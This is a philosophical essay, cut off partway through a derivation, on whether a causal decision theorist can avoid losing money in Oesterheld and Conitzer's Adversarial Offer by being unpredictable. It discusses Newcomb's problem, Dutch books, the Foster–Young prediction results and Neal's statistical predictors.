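# Can a Causal Decision Theorist Avoid Exploitation by Being Unpredictable?

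## The offer that takes money from a causal decision theorist

According to causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. According to its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), he chooses the act that makes good outcomes most probable, given that he chooses it. Philosophers have argued about the two since the 1970s, often over invented cases in which somebody has predicted what the agent will do, but the early cases left the dispute open. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) describes a sale in which a buyer who follows CDT loses money, on average, to any seller who can predict his choice slightly better than chance. Defenders of CDT can answer that the buyer might be unpredictable.

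### Newcomb's problem

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both rank acts by expected utility. Both multiply the value of an act's outcome in each possible state of the world by a probability and add up the results, but they use different probabilities. EDT uses the probability of the state given the act, so an act ranks higher for being evidence of a good outcome. CDT uses a probability that changes with the act only where the act would help cause the state.

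The two theories agree about most choices. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Studying makes a pass more likely and is also a sign of a pass, so both theories favour it if passing is worth the effort. They disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. Suppose that one gene causes both a disease and a taste for a pleasant habit. Taking up the habit is then a sign that the agent has the gene, but it does the agent no harm.

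The standard test is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. He may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before he chooses, a predictor with an excellent record put the million in the opaque box if it expected him to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected him to take both.

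Suppose the predictor is right nine times in ten. Under EDT, the opaque box alone is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, while both boxes together are worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000, so an agent who follows EDT takes only the opaque box. An agent who follows CDT assigns probability q to the million already being there, and nothing he does now can change q. For him, the opaque box is worth q × $1,000,000 and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever q is, so he takes both. Robert Stalnaker proposed this causal calculation in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper published it in 1978, along with the distinction between the two theories.

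People who take one box tend to leave with a million dollars, while people who take both tend to leave with a thousand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causalists reply that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality. *Why Take Both Boxes?*, by Spencer and Wells, attributes the difference to luck. People who regularly take one box nearly always choose in a room containing more than a million dollars, and people who regularly take both nearly always choose in a room containing a thousand. On this view, the second group ends up poorer because there is less money in their rooms, even though they take all the money available. Comparing average winnings is also a weak test more generally. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) points out that for almost any pair of decision theories, there is a case in which one does better on average than the other, and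 gives a case with several choices over time in which EDT predictably does worse. Oesterheld and Conitzer also accept that no theory can guarantee the highest winnings in every case, since someone could always offer prizes for using a rival theory.

The causalist in Newcomb's problem also never loses any money. He expects the opaque box to be empty, so he would pay at most $1,000 to play, and if he plays for free he ends up richer. It would count for more against CDT if its followers voluntarily handed over money. Exploitation here means getting an agent to voluntarily accept a deal that loses it money, in expectation or for certain, when it could have declined at no cost. Offering a prize to followers of some other theory is not exploitation in this sense, because an agent who misses the prize need not lose anything.

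A causal decision theorist who suspects that he is wrong about Newcomb's problem may not worry, since he will probably never meet such a predictor and the mistake will cost him almost nothing. He has more reason to worry about a problem in which someone else gets his money, because other people then have a motive to put him in it.

### The Adversarial Offer

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes, B1 and B2, for sale at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. The buyer and seller both believe that her prediction is accurate with probability 0.75. The buyer cares only about money and is risk-neutral. He has no coin or other chance device whose result she could not predict.

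His gain or loss, after the price, depends on what she predicted:

| | She predicted B1 | She predicted B2 | She predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| He buys B1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| He buys B2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| He buys nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

From the seller's side the calculation is short. A box that the buyer takes has money in it only if she predicted wrongly, and that happens with probability 0.25. On each sale she therefore expects to make

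$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25,

and the buyer expects to lose the same amount. Over a thousand sales she takes in $1,000, and about 250 of the boxes turn out to be full, which costs her $750. An agent who follows EDT does this sum before choosing. He asks how likely a box is to be full given that he buys it, gets the answer 0.25, and keeps his dollar.

The buyer who follows CDT does a different sum. Yesterday's prediction is out of his reach, so he must not let the act he is considering alter his view of what the boxes hold. He needs the plain probability that a box is full, before he takes his own choice into account as evidence. Let p1 be his probability that she predicted B1, p2 his probability that she predicted B2, and p0 his probability that she predicted no purchase. These add up to 1. Box B1 is full if she predicted anything other than B1, so its probability of being full is p0 + p2. For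 B2 the probability is p0 + p1. Together they come to

(p0 + p2) + (p0 + p1) = 1 + p0,

which is at least 1. Two numbers that add up to 1 or more cannot both be below one half. At least one box therefore has, in his eyes, a probability of one half or more of holding $3, and buying it has an expected value of at least

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

Declining is worth nothing, so he buys. The derivation puts no condition on his beliefs except that the three probabilities add up to 1, so thinking more about the seller's habits won't change his decision.

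The buyer judges the seller's accuracy correctly. Suppose he is sure he will buy a box, thinks himself equally likely to buy either one, and knows that the seller predicts correctly three times in four. He then considers the two predictions equally likely, so he gives each box a probability of 0.5 of being full and values it at $1.50. Once he buys B1, he updates on that choice as he would on any other fact. His probability that B1 is full drops to 0.25 and its value to him drops to $0.75, so he has paid a dollar for something he now values at 75 cents. As Oesterheld and Conitzer observe, his view of the deal matches the seller's as soon as he has paid, and he knew beforehand that it would.

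Leaning towards one box does not help either, because the more firmly he expects to take one box, the better the other looks. If he thinks it 80 per cent likely that he will take B1, he must put the probability that she predicted B1 at 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. B2 then looks worth $1.95 and B1 only $1.05.

In Newcomb's problem, the causalist can say that he was unlucky to face an empty opaque box. This excuse is hard to apply to the Adversarial Offer, where at least one of the two boxes always holds $3, whatever the seller predicted. He can still criticize the agent who declines to buy. If the seller predicted this, she put $3 in both boxes, and the agent gave up a sure profit of $2. That is true, and he makes the same kind of criticism of people who leave $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem, but in the Adversarial Offer the people who follow his advice lose money on average.

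The seller doesn't need to know more than the buyer about what is in the boxes. An outside predictor could fill them and pass them to her unopened. It also makes no difference whether she follows CDT or EDT.

### Paying to avoid the offer

If the buyer loses only in expectation, the causalist can reply that the purchase was good by his own standard, because the two theories disagree about what an agent should "expect" from an act. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore extended the case so that the buyer loses money for certain. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and a diachronic one if the deals come at different times. The Adversarial Offer itself would be a Dutch book if the seller never erred, but the extended case guarantees a loss even when the seller's accuracy is 0.75.

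The scheme would fail if the seller let the buyer return his box for a small fee. The buyer would gladly return it, since he regrets the purchase at once. But a buyer who knows the rules can foresee this, and if he expects to return the box and lose the fee, he has no reason to buy it. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore placed the additional choice before the sale.

The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she proposes to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. She does not try to predict whether he will accept, and he cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

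He reasons on Monday that, as a follower of CDT, he will buy one of the boxes on Tuesday. Because that purchase is still in the future, he forecasts its result as an onlooker would. The box he buys will be full with probability 0.25, so letting the sale go ahead is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Paying to cancel is worth −$0.20, so he pays. He has lost twenty cents for certain, though he could have declined both offers and lost nothing.

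The prospect of Tuesday's purchase makes the sure loss possible. The Monday payment is not itself the mistake, since an agent who followed EDT on Monday and knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay. The seller hopes that he will refuse, because she expects to make $0.25 on Tuesday.

Causalists already accept that they will sometimes disagree with their earlier selves. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines him, a causalist would pay to bind himself to taking one box, but afterwards he takes both. He can explain the change, because only the earlier commitment could influence the contents of the box. In the sale with the opt-out, the prediction is already in place by Monday, and the only thing that changes by Tuesday is that Tuesday's choice has become his present one.

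Philosophers disagree about how much a sure loss across several choices proves. The causalist's argument for taking both boxes rests on the principle that you should not choose an act if you know that it would leave you worse off than some identifiable alternative. According to Wolfgang Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts supports a matching one for sequences of acts. The buyer who pays on Monday violates the principle for sequences. In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer opposes CDT but doubts that such losses show anyone to be irrational, citing a case he adapts from Ahmed.

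In this case an agent may take an opaque box alone or together with $10. The opaque box holds $50 if a reliable predictor expected her to take it alone, and a debt of $50 if the predictor expected her to take both. Before looking inside she must also bet. She can risk $75 to win $25 if the prediction is right, or risk $25 to win $75 if it is wrong. Taking the opaque box alone and betting that the prediction is wrong would guarantee her $25. A causalist who thinks the two possible contents equally likely takes both and then bets that the prediction is right, as almost anyone would at that stage, which guarantees a loss of $15. Spencer finds neither step irrational. If he is right, the opt-out version shows less than it seems to, and the argument depends more on the original sale, which involves a single choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that Dutch books supply some of the most influential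 arguments for maximising expected utility. They think it odd to accept such arguments for expected utility but not follow them any further.

### Earlier and parallel cases

The oldest problem related to the Adversarial Offer is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory. A man must choose between two cities, knowing that Death has predicted where he will go and is waiting for him there. Whichever city he settles on, the other then looks safer. Unlike the Adversarial Offer, the story involves no money and gives him no third option that would let him leave unharmed.

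Spencer and Wells devised a case with a third option. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor, the Frustrater, has divided $100 between the boxes. If the Frustrater expected her to take one box, he put all $100 in the other, and if he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each. Spencer and Wells think that an ideally rational agent must take the envelope. A follower of CDT never does, because whatever she believes about the boxes, their expected values add up to $100, so at least one box has an expected value of $50 or more.

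The proof has the same structure as the one for the Adversarial Offer, and the agent does badly in the same way, but she cannot lose money because she pays nothing. Spencer and Wells still defend the causalist's choice of both boxes in Newcomb's problem, on other grounds. That choice may be difficult to reconcile with taking the envelope in the envelope problem. Borchert and Spencer built a hybrid of the two problems in *Newcomb, Frustrated* to show how difficult it is.

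Spencer later added a choice that the agent makes before she meets the Frustrater. In Room #1 she receives $35. In Room #2 she faces the Frustrater, with its envelope of $40. An agent who knows that she always follows CDT also knows that in Room #2 she will pass over the envelope and very probably open an empty box. Even if she gives herself one chance in five of outwitting the Frustrater, and some chance that each box holds $50, the expected value of Room #2 is only $26 in Spencer's example. So she takes the $35, although she could have had $40 by entering Room #2 and taking the envelope. Spencer objects that a rational agent never needs to protect herself from her own way of choosing. By the definition of exploitation given above, this agent is not exploited, since she ends up $35 richer. Spencer uses the word more broadly, for anyone who takes a sequence of options that guarantees less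 than another available sequence would have guaranteed.

Several people reached similar arguments at about the same time. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Abram Demski added a side bet to Death in Damascus. The bet costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if the man survives. While he is choosing, he gives himself an even chance of survival and values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 units, so he accepts. Immediately after he chooses, before he learns anything else, he is offered half a unit now if he agrees to pay 3 units should he survive. He now sees no chance of surviving, so he accepts this too. The two payments of 3 cancel, leaving him half a unit worse off whether he lives or dies. Demski, who had corresponded with Oesterheld about the idea, concluded that CDT's expectations ought to agree with EDT's. A reader replied that the argument works for Death in Damascus but not for every case in which CDT's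 and EDT's expectations differ, and Demski later replaced his argument with a revised one.

Stuart Armstrong described a repeated game online. In each round, the player says "zero" or "one", or leaves. If a predictor has guessed his word, he loses 1 unit and plays again. If not, he gains 3 units and the game ends. Before each round, a follower of CDT believes that one of the two words has at least an even chance of success, so he expects to gain at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 unit by saying it. Against a perfect predictor, he keeps playing and loses every round. Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* offers the agent a free $1,000 for waiting five minutes before she chooses between two boxes, one of which holds $1,000,000. A brain scan has already identified the box she will ultimately choose. A follower of CDT declines the $1,000, even though she can foresee that this will leave her $1,000 poorer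 and no better off in any other way.

### The defence from unpredictability

In all these cases someone predicts what the agent will do, and the cases are designed so that the agent cannot prevent it. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume from the outset that the buyer has no unpredictable coin. Spencer and Wells assume that their agent either cannot leave the choice to chance or would be unwise to try, because the Frustrater is good at detecting such attempts and punishes them severely. Much depends on these assumptions. If the buyer in the Adversarial Offer had a fair coin that the seller could not predict, he could buy B1 on heads and B2 on tails. The box he bought would then be full at least half the time, so he would gain at least $0.50 per purchase on average, at the seller's expense.

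Oesterheld and Conitzer consider five replies a causalist might make. He can say that nobody could set up such a sale, that the sale is irrelevant to the merits of a decision theory, or that buying a box is acceptable. He can also modify CDT or give it up. They think the first reply would be the most convincing if it could be defended, since a buyer who can never face a competent predictor cannot lose money to one.

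One version of the reply is that nobody can accurately predict an agent who follows CDT, perhaps because he can reason about the prediction and depart from it. A causalist who finds this too strong may say instead that the seller would need high accuracy, and that a wary buyer can at least keep her accuracy close to chance. Oesterheld and Conitzer disagree, arguing that a seller who does any better than chance can adjust the sum in the boxes and still make a profit. A causalist may also grant that people are predictable when they rely on their own reasoning, but say that the buyer can always toss a coin.

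## Whether an accurate predictor of such an agent is impossible

To profit from the Adversarial Offer, the seller must be able to predict the buyer to some degree. A defender of CDT who calls this impossible may mean that free choices are unpredictable, that two clever reasoners cannot both out-think each other, that a person cannot predict a choice he is still making, or that anyone predictable is not really following CDT. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. The seller's edge is her accuracy minus the accuracy of blind guessing, which is one half when the buyer is certain to take one of two boxes. Since she can profit from any edge, however small, a claim protects the buyer only if it implies that she has none.

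### Free and undetermined choices

According to the argument from freedom, a person who chooses freely could choose otherwise, so nothing settles what he will do until he chooses, and a predictor has no basis for a prediction. Many philosophers disagree, because they think a choice can be free even if earlier causes determined it. But even if they are wrong, the argument doesn't show that the buyer is safe from exploitation.

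Suppose nothing settles which box the buyer will take until he takes it, but he has a 60 per cent chance of taking B1 and a 40 per cent chance of taking B2. A seller who knows this predicts B1 every time and is right in 60 per cent of cases. If the buyer's chance of taking B1 is p, the best accuracy anyone can reach is the larger of p and 1 − p, which is more than one half unless p is one half. Indeterminism rules out certainty about his choice, but it gives no reason to expect the two chances to be equal.

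*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) gives a similar example for a whole population facing Newcomb's problem. Everyone chooses using a chance device, and half of them take one box with probability 0.8, while the other half do so with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart is right 80 per cent of the time, although she cannot foresee the result of any single draw.

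A buyer who was always exactly as likely to choose either box would in effect be choosing by a fair coin. The Adversarial Offer excludes such a buyer by assumption, and his protection would come from randomising, whether or not he had free will.

### Two reasoners who try to out-think each other

Suppose the seller predicts the buyer's choice by simulating his deliberation step by step. The buyer knows this, so he simulates hers, finds out which box she expects him to take, and takes the other. To finish her simulation of him, she must finish his simulation of her, which contains her simulation of him, and so on without end. They cannot both succeed, because her prediction would have to match his choice and his choice would have to differ from her prediction.

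This does not settle which of them fails. Suppose the buyer's first thought is to take B1. After one step of reasoning, he expects the seller to have foreseen this and switches to B2, and after two steps he switches back. A seller who knows how many steps he usually takes can predict which box he will take. He could vary the number in a way she can't foresee, but he would then be relying on chance again, not on superior reasoning. She may not need to consider his reasoning if she has a record of what similar buyers did. In the Adversarial Offer, the buyer himself believes that she is right three times in four, so he does not expect to outwit her.

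Game theorists have proved a result that resembles the regress. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, studied players who repeatedly play games like matching pennies. In that game, players A and B each show heads or tails at the same time. A wins if the pennies match, and B wins if they don't. A is like the seller, who wants her prediction to match the choice, and B is like a buyer who has to take one of the boxes.

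If the players compete for a dollar and both know it, the game has one Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. In this equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability one half. Each can correctly predict the other's probabilities, though not the other's choice on a particular play, and that is good prediction in Foster and Young's sense.

They then replaced the dollar with a different treat for each outcome: an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips. A single random draw before the first round fixes each player's private tastes. If B's past choices lead A to expect tails, A plays tails to match. If B is also a good predictor, she foresees this and plays heads, which makes A's forecast wrong. Both players can forecast well only if at least one of them is really randomising.

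A perfectly rational player randomises only when heads and tails have exactly the same expected utility for her. Suppose that after ten rounds, B assigns a probability of 0.127 to A playing heads. B is indifferent only if this number exactly balances her utilities for the four treats. She can reach only finitely many different forecasts from ten rounds of play, while her utilities could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so the probability of an exact balance is zero. In any given round, then, at least one player is making a bad forecast.

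James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead. They supposed that both players forecast accurately over a long stretch of rounds. Either player can secure roughly zero by playing fifty-fifty, and their winnings add up to roughly zero, so neither can expect to win much. If one were nearly certain to play heads, the other would foresee it and win too much. So both must randomise in every round of the stretch. For that, they would again have to be exactly indifferent, which has probability zero.

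Foster and Young's theorem covers two-person games that are close to zero-sum and in which every equilibrium gives each action some probability. The players are perfectly rational, value later rounds less than earlier ones, do not know each other's payoffs and learn only from the actions they observe. The theorem holds for any initial beliefs and any way of learning from those actions. A player "learns to predict" if the average squared error of his forecasts shrinks to zero over time, which allows for occasional mistakes. If the uncertainty about payoffs is small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict. According to the published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, the forecast probability of some action differs substantially from the true one "a positive fraction of the time".

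The theorem gives the buyer less protection than its title suggests. It guarantees that at least one player fails to learn to predict the other, but that player could be the buyer. It applies to players who learn only from past actions, whereas a seller might question the buyer, scan his brain or study other people like him. It also requires payoffs to be private, whereas the seller in the Adversarial Offer knows that the buyer cares only about money. Foster and Young mention a further exception, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993. Both players learn to predict each other if each initially gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using. John Nachbar has argued that this condition is hard to meet in practice.

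Foster and Young's standard of prediction also differs from the one that matters in the sale. Suppose the seller thinks B1 is 60 per cent likely when the buyer is certain to take it. Her error is large by their measure, but she still guesses the right box. By contrast, a seller who knows that a buyer randomises evenly has a perfect forecast but earns nothing from it.

Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may find regularities in the behaviour of players who cannot predict each other. In their game with treats, players who think only about the current round practically never randomise, so somebody who knew B's tastes, her way of forecasting and the history of play could calculate what she would do next. She is hard to predict because A does not have this information, and perfect rationality does not prevent him from getting it.

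### Predicting one's own choice

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn have both argued that a person cannot assign probabilities to his own options while he is deciding between them. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. One argument for this view starts from the common idea that a person's probabilities are the odds at which he would bet. Suppose the buyer is offered a ticket that pays $10 if he takes B1. He can buy it, take B1 and collect, so the price he would pay depends on how much he wants the $10 and is little evidence of what he expected to do before the offer. Another argument is that a buyer who was already certain he would not take B2 would no longer be deciding whether to take it.

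James Joyce and Alan Hájek are among the philosophers who reject the ban on predicting one's own choice. Opponents of the ban can answer that betting is only one way to measure belief, and a poor one when the bet would change the event it is about. Certainty might end deliberation, but a diner may give a probability of 0.8 to ordering his usual dish and still be making up his mind.

If the ban held, it would also cause trouble for CDT in the Adversarial Offer. The proof that the buyer should buy uses only his probabilities for what the seller predicted, so at first the ban seems not to touch it. But suppose he is sure to take one of the boxes and knows that her accuracy is 0.75. If his probability of taking B1 is a, his probability that she predicted B1 must be

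0.75a + 0.25(1 − a) = 0.25 + 0.5a.

He can work out the first number from the second, so to keep to the ban he would have to have neither. He would still know that, whatever the value of a, at least one box is worth $1.50 or more, but he wouldn't know which, and CDT would give him no way to choose between them. He would keep his money only if he found a reason outside CDT to decline.

The ban also doesn't affect the version with the opt-out, because on Monday the buyer is predicting a later choice, not one he is currently making.

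None of this limits what the seller can do, because she isn't deciding which box the buyer will take. If she bets on B1, she cannot win by taking B1 herself, so the odds she accepts can reflect what she expects. She can also be certain of his choice without ending any deliberation of her own. Neal accordingly uses two sets of probabilities, one for an outside observer with a record of past predictions and one for the person making the choice. A ban on the chooser's probabilities would not affect the observer's.

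*Evidence, decision and causality* (Ahmed 2014) has a chapter on defences of CDT that rely on unpredictability. Spohn, who shares the ban with Levi, later took a view of Newcomb's problem that makes the predictor's task easier. Neal reports that Spohn treats the agent as having decided before the prediction, even if he has not yet considered the question, because considering it only brings out a view he already holds. If Spohn is right, the predictor has something to detect before the agent starts to think. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and end up with a quite different one.

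### Whether a predictable agent can follow CDT

Ordinary people are somewhat predictable, even in games where being predictable hurts them. A causalist can admit this and say that such people only aim to follow CDT. On this view, following CDT includes being unpredictable to the seller, either by out-thinking her often enough or by choosing randomly enough. A buyer who regularly loses money to her has failed to follow the theory, so his losses don't count against it.

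Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the buyer could be a deterministic computer program whose source code the seller has. Such a program could take in a description of the sale, form probabilities for the seller's prediction, calculate the causal expected value of each option and output the best one, breaking ties alphabetically. If it assigns the two predictions equal probability, the boxes tie and it buys B1. The day before, the seller runs the same code on the same description, sees the answer and puts her $3 in B2. She can predict a cleverer program just as perfectly by running it, unless it can draw on random bits that she cannot read.

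The program carries out CDT's calculation at every step and acts on the result. To deny that it follows CDT, the causalist has to say that no deterministic program with known code can follow CDT, however it works, a reply that Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory. This reply also implies, oddly, that the program would follow CDT while its code was secret but stop following it once a seller obtained a copy, even if its beliefs and calculation stayed the same.

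Newcomb's problem makes the claim even harder to accept. A causalist takes both boxes whatever he believes about the prediction, so he is about as predictable as anyone can be, yet nobody concludes that he has failed to follow CDT. In the Adversarial Offer, too, the seller can be sure that the causalist will buy a box and only has to guess which one. The causalist would have to say that CDT demands unpredictability only in the choice of which box to buy. The instruction to choose the act with the best expected effects contains no such demand, and the main reason to add it is that he loses money without it.

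Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a causalist who grants that predictable agents can exist but says that CDT was never meant for them, and that testing it on them is like testing a car under water. They expect few decision theorists to like this answer, because the Adversarial Offer closely resembles the problem that is supposed to show CDT's superiority. If CDT could not guide predictable agents, people would still want a theory that could. Oesterheld and Conitzer give artificial agents that run on computer programs as an obvious example of agents that would need one. Somewhat predictable human beings would need one too.

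The program example extends to physical agents. If an agent chooses deterministically, somebody could in principle predict it by building or emulating an atom-by-atom copy and watching what the copy does. David Lewis, a causalist, thought that simulating a person with a replica was the best example of a process that could predict that person. The argument is less secure for humans than for programs. Neal notes that classical physics would allow a perfect copy in principle, but quantum physics does not allow anybody to duplicate a physical state exactly without disturbing it. Whether a good enough copy is possible depends on whether thinking involves only coarse features of the brain, which nobody knows. Neal guesses that one could create a conscious being quite similar to a given person, but that for some people this being would have a significant probability of choosing differently.

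Digital computers don't have this problem, because engineers design them so that their states can be copied. Someone could run a copy of a program on a faster machine, in the same simulated environment, and learn its choice before the original made it. Anyone who claims that no agent following CDT can be predicted accurately must therefore account for programs that follow CDT, even if no one ever manages to copy a person.

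### Prediction from ordinary information

A causalist might grant all this and still think that accurate predictors of human beings exist only in science fiction. Ahmed, who rejects CDT, says much the same about a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right nine times in ten. Neal disagrees. He supports CDT and recommends taking both boxes whenever the predictor works by ordinary means, so he has no stake in making the theory look exploitable.

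Neal's predictor sorts people into categories and finds out how often the members of each category take one box. For example, she could form 16 categories by asking whether a person was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 centimetres tall and has a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. These attributes don't have to cause the choice. Height, for instance, may be informative only because it is related to sex. Neal's main premise is that groups of people differ, on average, in nearly everything they do, and that it would be a strange coincidence if choices in Newcomb's problem were an exception.

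In one of Neal's worked examples, people fall into two categories. The larger contains 80 per cent of people, of whom 5 per cent take one box, and the smaller contains 20 per cent, of whom 55 per cent take one box. If the predictor always predicts the majority choice in a person's category, she correctly predicts 73 per cent of one-boxers and 89 per cent of two-boxers. Neal wants her to be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, so he lets her randomise. She predicts one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9 per cent of the larger, which makes her 77 per cent accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. In a second example, with three categories, the highest accuracy she can achieve equally for both is 70.7 per cent.

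The predictor would have to collect the figures by putting many people in what they believed was a real Newcomb problem and watching what they did. She could not yet predict well, so she would have to fake her record at first and repeat the exercise until her advertised accuracy matched her actual accuracy. Neal admits that this would be expensive and ethically dubious, but these are ordinary practical difficulties.

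A 1992 experiment provides a little evidence. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had 40 people make a series of choices, then gave them a Newcomb problem with small stakes and falsely told them that a computer program had used the earlier choices to predict their decision. According to Neal, they reported that a simple rule applied to the earlier choices would have correctly predicted 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. He thinks these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky picked the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on.

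A seller of boxes would have an easier task than Neal's predictor in some ways. She does not need to be equally accurate for buyers of B1 and buyers of B2, and she does not need to convince anyone of her accuracy, because a follower of CDT buys a box regardless of what he believes about her. She could also collect her records from earlier sales. But her customers would have a stronger reason to resist prediction, since every buyer in the Adversarial Offer hopes that the seller is wrong, whereas people who take one box in Newcomb's problem hope that the predictor is right. Choices between two similar boxes may also differ less from group to group than opinions about Newcomb's problem do. Neal's argument makes it plausible that she could find some edge, but his figures of 70 to 77 per cent come from invented populations and so do not show how large it would be.

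Sorting people into categories would not give a predictor an accuracy such as 99.99 per cent, because a person's choice may depend on whether a certain memory surfaces while he is thinking, or whether his pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal concludes that near-perfect prediction would require a detailed simulation of the person's thoughts and surroundings. On the view of consciousness he adopts, the simulated person would also be conscious, and somebody facing the boxes could not tell whether he was the real person or the simulation.

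This uncertainty changes what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem. If the agent is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. Suppose he gives each possibility a probability of one half and wants the real person to do well. Taking one box then has an expected advantage of

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

If the seller predicted the buyer's choice by simulating him, a causal decision theorist could no longer treat the contents of the boxes as beyond his influence, because he might be the simulated buyer whose choice decides which box stays empty. But the original Adversarial Offer needs an accuracy of only 75 per cent, and a predictor who reaches that by sorting people into categories gives the buyer no reason to suspect that he is a simulation.

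### The buyer who thinks he is an exception

A predictor's overall record may not apply to every individual. Neal therefore adds a condition to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor's accuracy is R, then nothing the agent knows about himself should rationally lead him to a different probability that the prediction is correct, given the act he chooses. With C for a correct prediction, A for either act and B for everything relevant that the agent knows, the condition is

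Pr(C | A and B) = R.

B covers the agent's past, his moods, the progress of his thinking and anything he knows about the predictor's method. In the Adversarial Offer, the condition requires a buyer who takes B1 to think there is a 75 per cent chance that the seller predicted B1, even after considering everything he knows about himself.

Neal illustrates how the condition can fail with a story by Christopher Viger and two co-authors. On a game show, an oracle called Cassandra has predicted the contestants' choices with 99 per cent accuracy. Cassandra asked one contestant only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy, which she is. Nearly all her classmates favour taking both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her own choice gives her no further evidence about the box, so she should take both boxes under either EDT or CDT.

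Neal then changes the story so that the student has only just started her degree, does not know what other philosophy students think about the problem, and used to be a military intelligence officer. She may reason that Cassandra could be right about 99 per cent of philosophy students without having any idea what a former intelligence officer would do. In that case she has no reason to apply the figure to herself.

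A buyer could argue in the same way. Suppose the seller is right 75 per cent of the time overall, but can do no better than chance with one buyer in five. She must be right about 81 per cent of the time with the others, since 0.8 × 0.8125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.75. A buyer who knows that he belongs to the unpredictable fifth can expect to gain $0.50 from a purchase, and EDT would recommend buying as well. The seller still makes $0.25 per sale on average, because she earns an average of about $0.44 per sale from the more predictable buyers.

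A buyer can be unusual and still be predictable. In one of Neal's calculations, a predictor with an overall accuracy of 0.7 sorts people into two equally large categories. Each person also knows whether he has a private trait that the predictor ignores and that 80 per cent of people share. He starts with no idea how the trait affects people's choices. Someone with the trait should then estimate the predictor's accuracy in his own case at about 0.73, and someone without it at about 0.56. The person without it discounts the predictor's record because it comes mostly from people unlike him, but he should still expect the predictor to do better than chance. With other starting beliefs, the estimate can fall below one half. In Neal's most extreme example, someone in a small category, with firm views about how its members choose, gives a probability of only 0.29 that the predictor was right about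 him.

If a predictor is right 99.99 per cent of the time, very few people can be exceptions, and it takes strong evidence for someone to believe that he is one of them. At 75 per cent, many people can be. The seller's modest accuracy makes her realistic, but it also makes it easier for a buyer to doubt that her record applies to him.

Many buyers will have such doubts without good reason. A buyer may switch to B2 at the last moment because of an argument he thinks is original, even though half the people in his category have thought of it too. A predictor can make well-founded doubts rarer, as Neal suggests, by keeping her categories secret or by making them so narrow that traits unusual in the general population are common within them. She could also check how often she has been right about people who considered themselves exceptions.

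A buyer who has good evidence that he is an exception is not in the Adversarial Offer as Oesterheld and Conitzer describe it, since they stipulate that he believes the seller's prediction to be 75 per cent accurate. The purchase may be a good deal for him. To defend CDT this way, a causalist would have to show that everyone who follows the theory always has such evidence. But a seller can keep separate records of which boxes followers of CDT take, and they cannot all be exceptions to those records.

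## How small an edge the predictor needs

A seller who relies on records of earlier sales may predict her buyers only slightly better than chance. In the original Adversarial Offer, she is right 75 per cent of the time and makes 25 cents per sale. If she were right only 60 per cent of the time, 40 per cent of the boxes she sold would hold $3, and she would lose 20 cents per sale. But Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that she can profit from any edge over chance by offering a smaller prize, so a buyer who follows CDT is safe only if he is "completely unpredictable".

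### Choosing the prize

Suppose each box still costs $1. Let X be the prize in dollars and a the seller's accuracy. A follower of CDT always buys a box if the prize is large enough, so the seller only has to predict which one. She then puts X in the other box.

The prize must be large enough for him to buy. As in the original offer, he gives at least one box a probability of one half or more of being full. The box that looks better to him is therefore worth at least X/2, and he is sure to buy it if X/2 > 1, that is, if

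X > 2.

The prize must also be small enough for her to make money. She receives $1 and gives away X whenever she predicted wrongly, which happens with probability 1 − a. Her expected profit per sale is

1 − (1 − a)X,

which is positive if

X < 1/(1 − a).

Any prize between these two limits makes him buy and earns her a profit. If she is right exactly half the time, both limits are $2 and no prize works. If her accuracy is 1/2 + e, where e is her edge, the upper limit becomes

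1/(1/2 − e) = 2/(1 − 2e),

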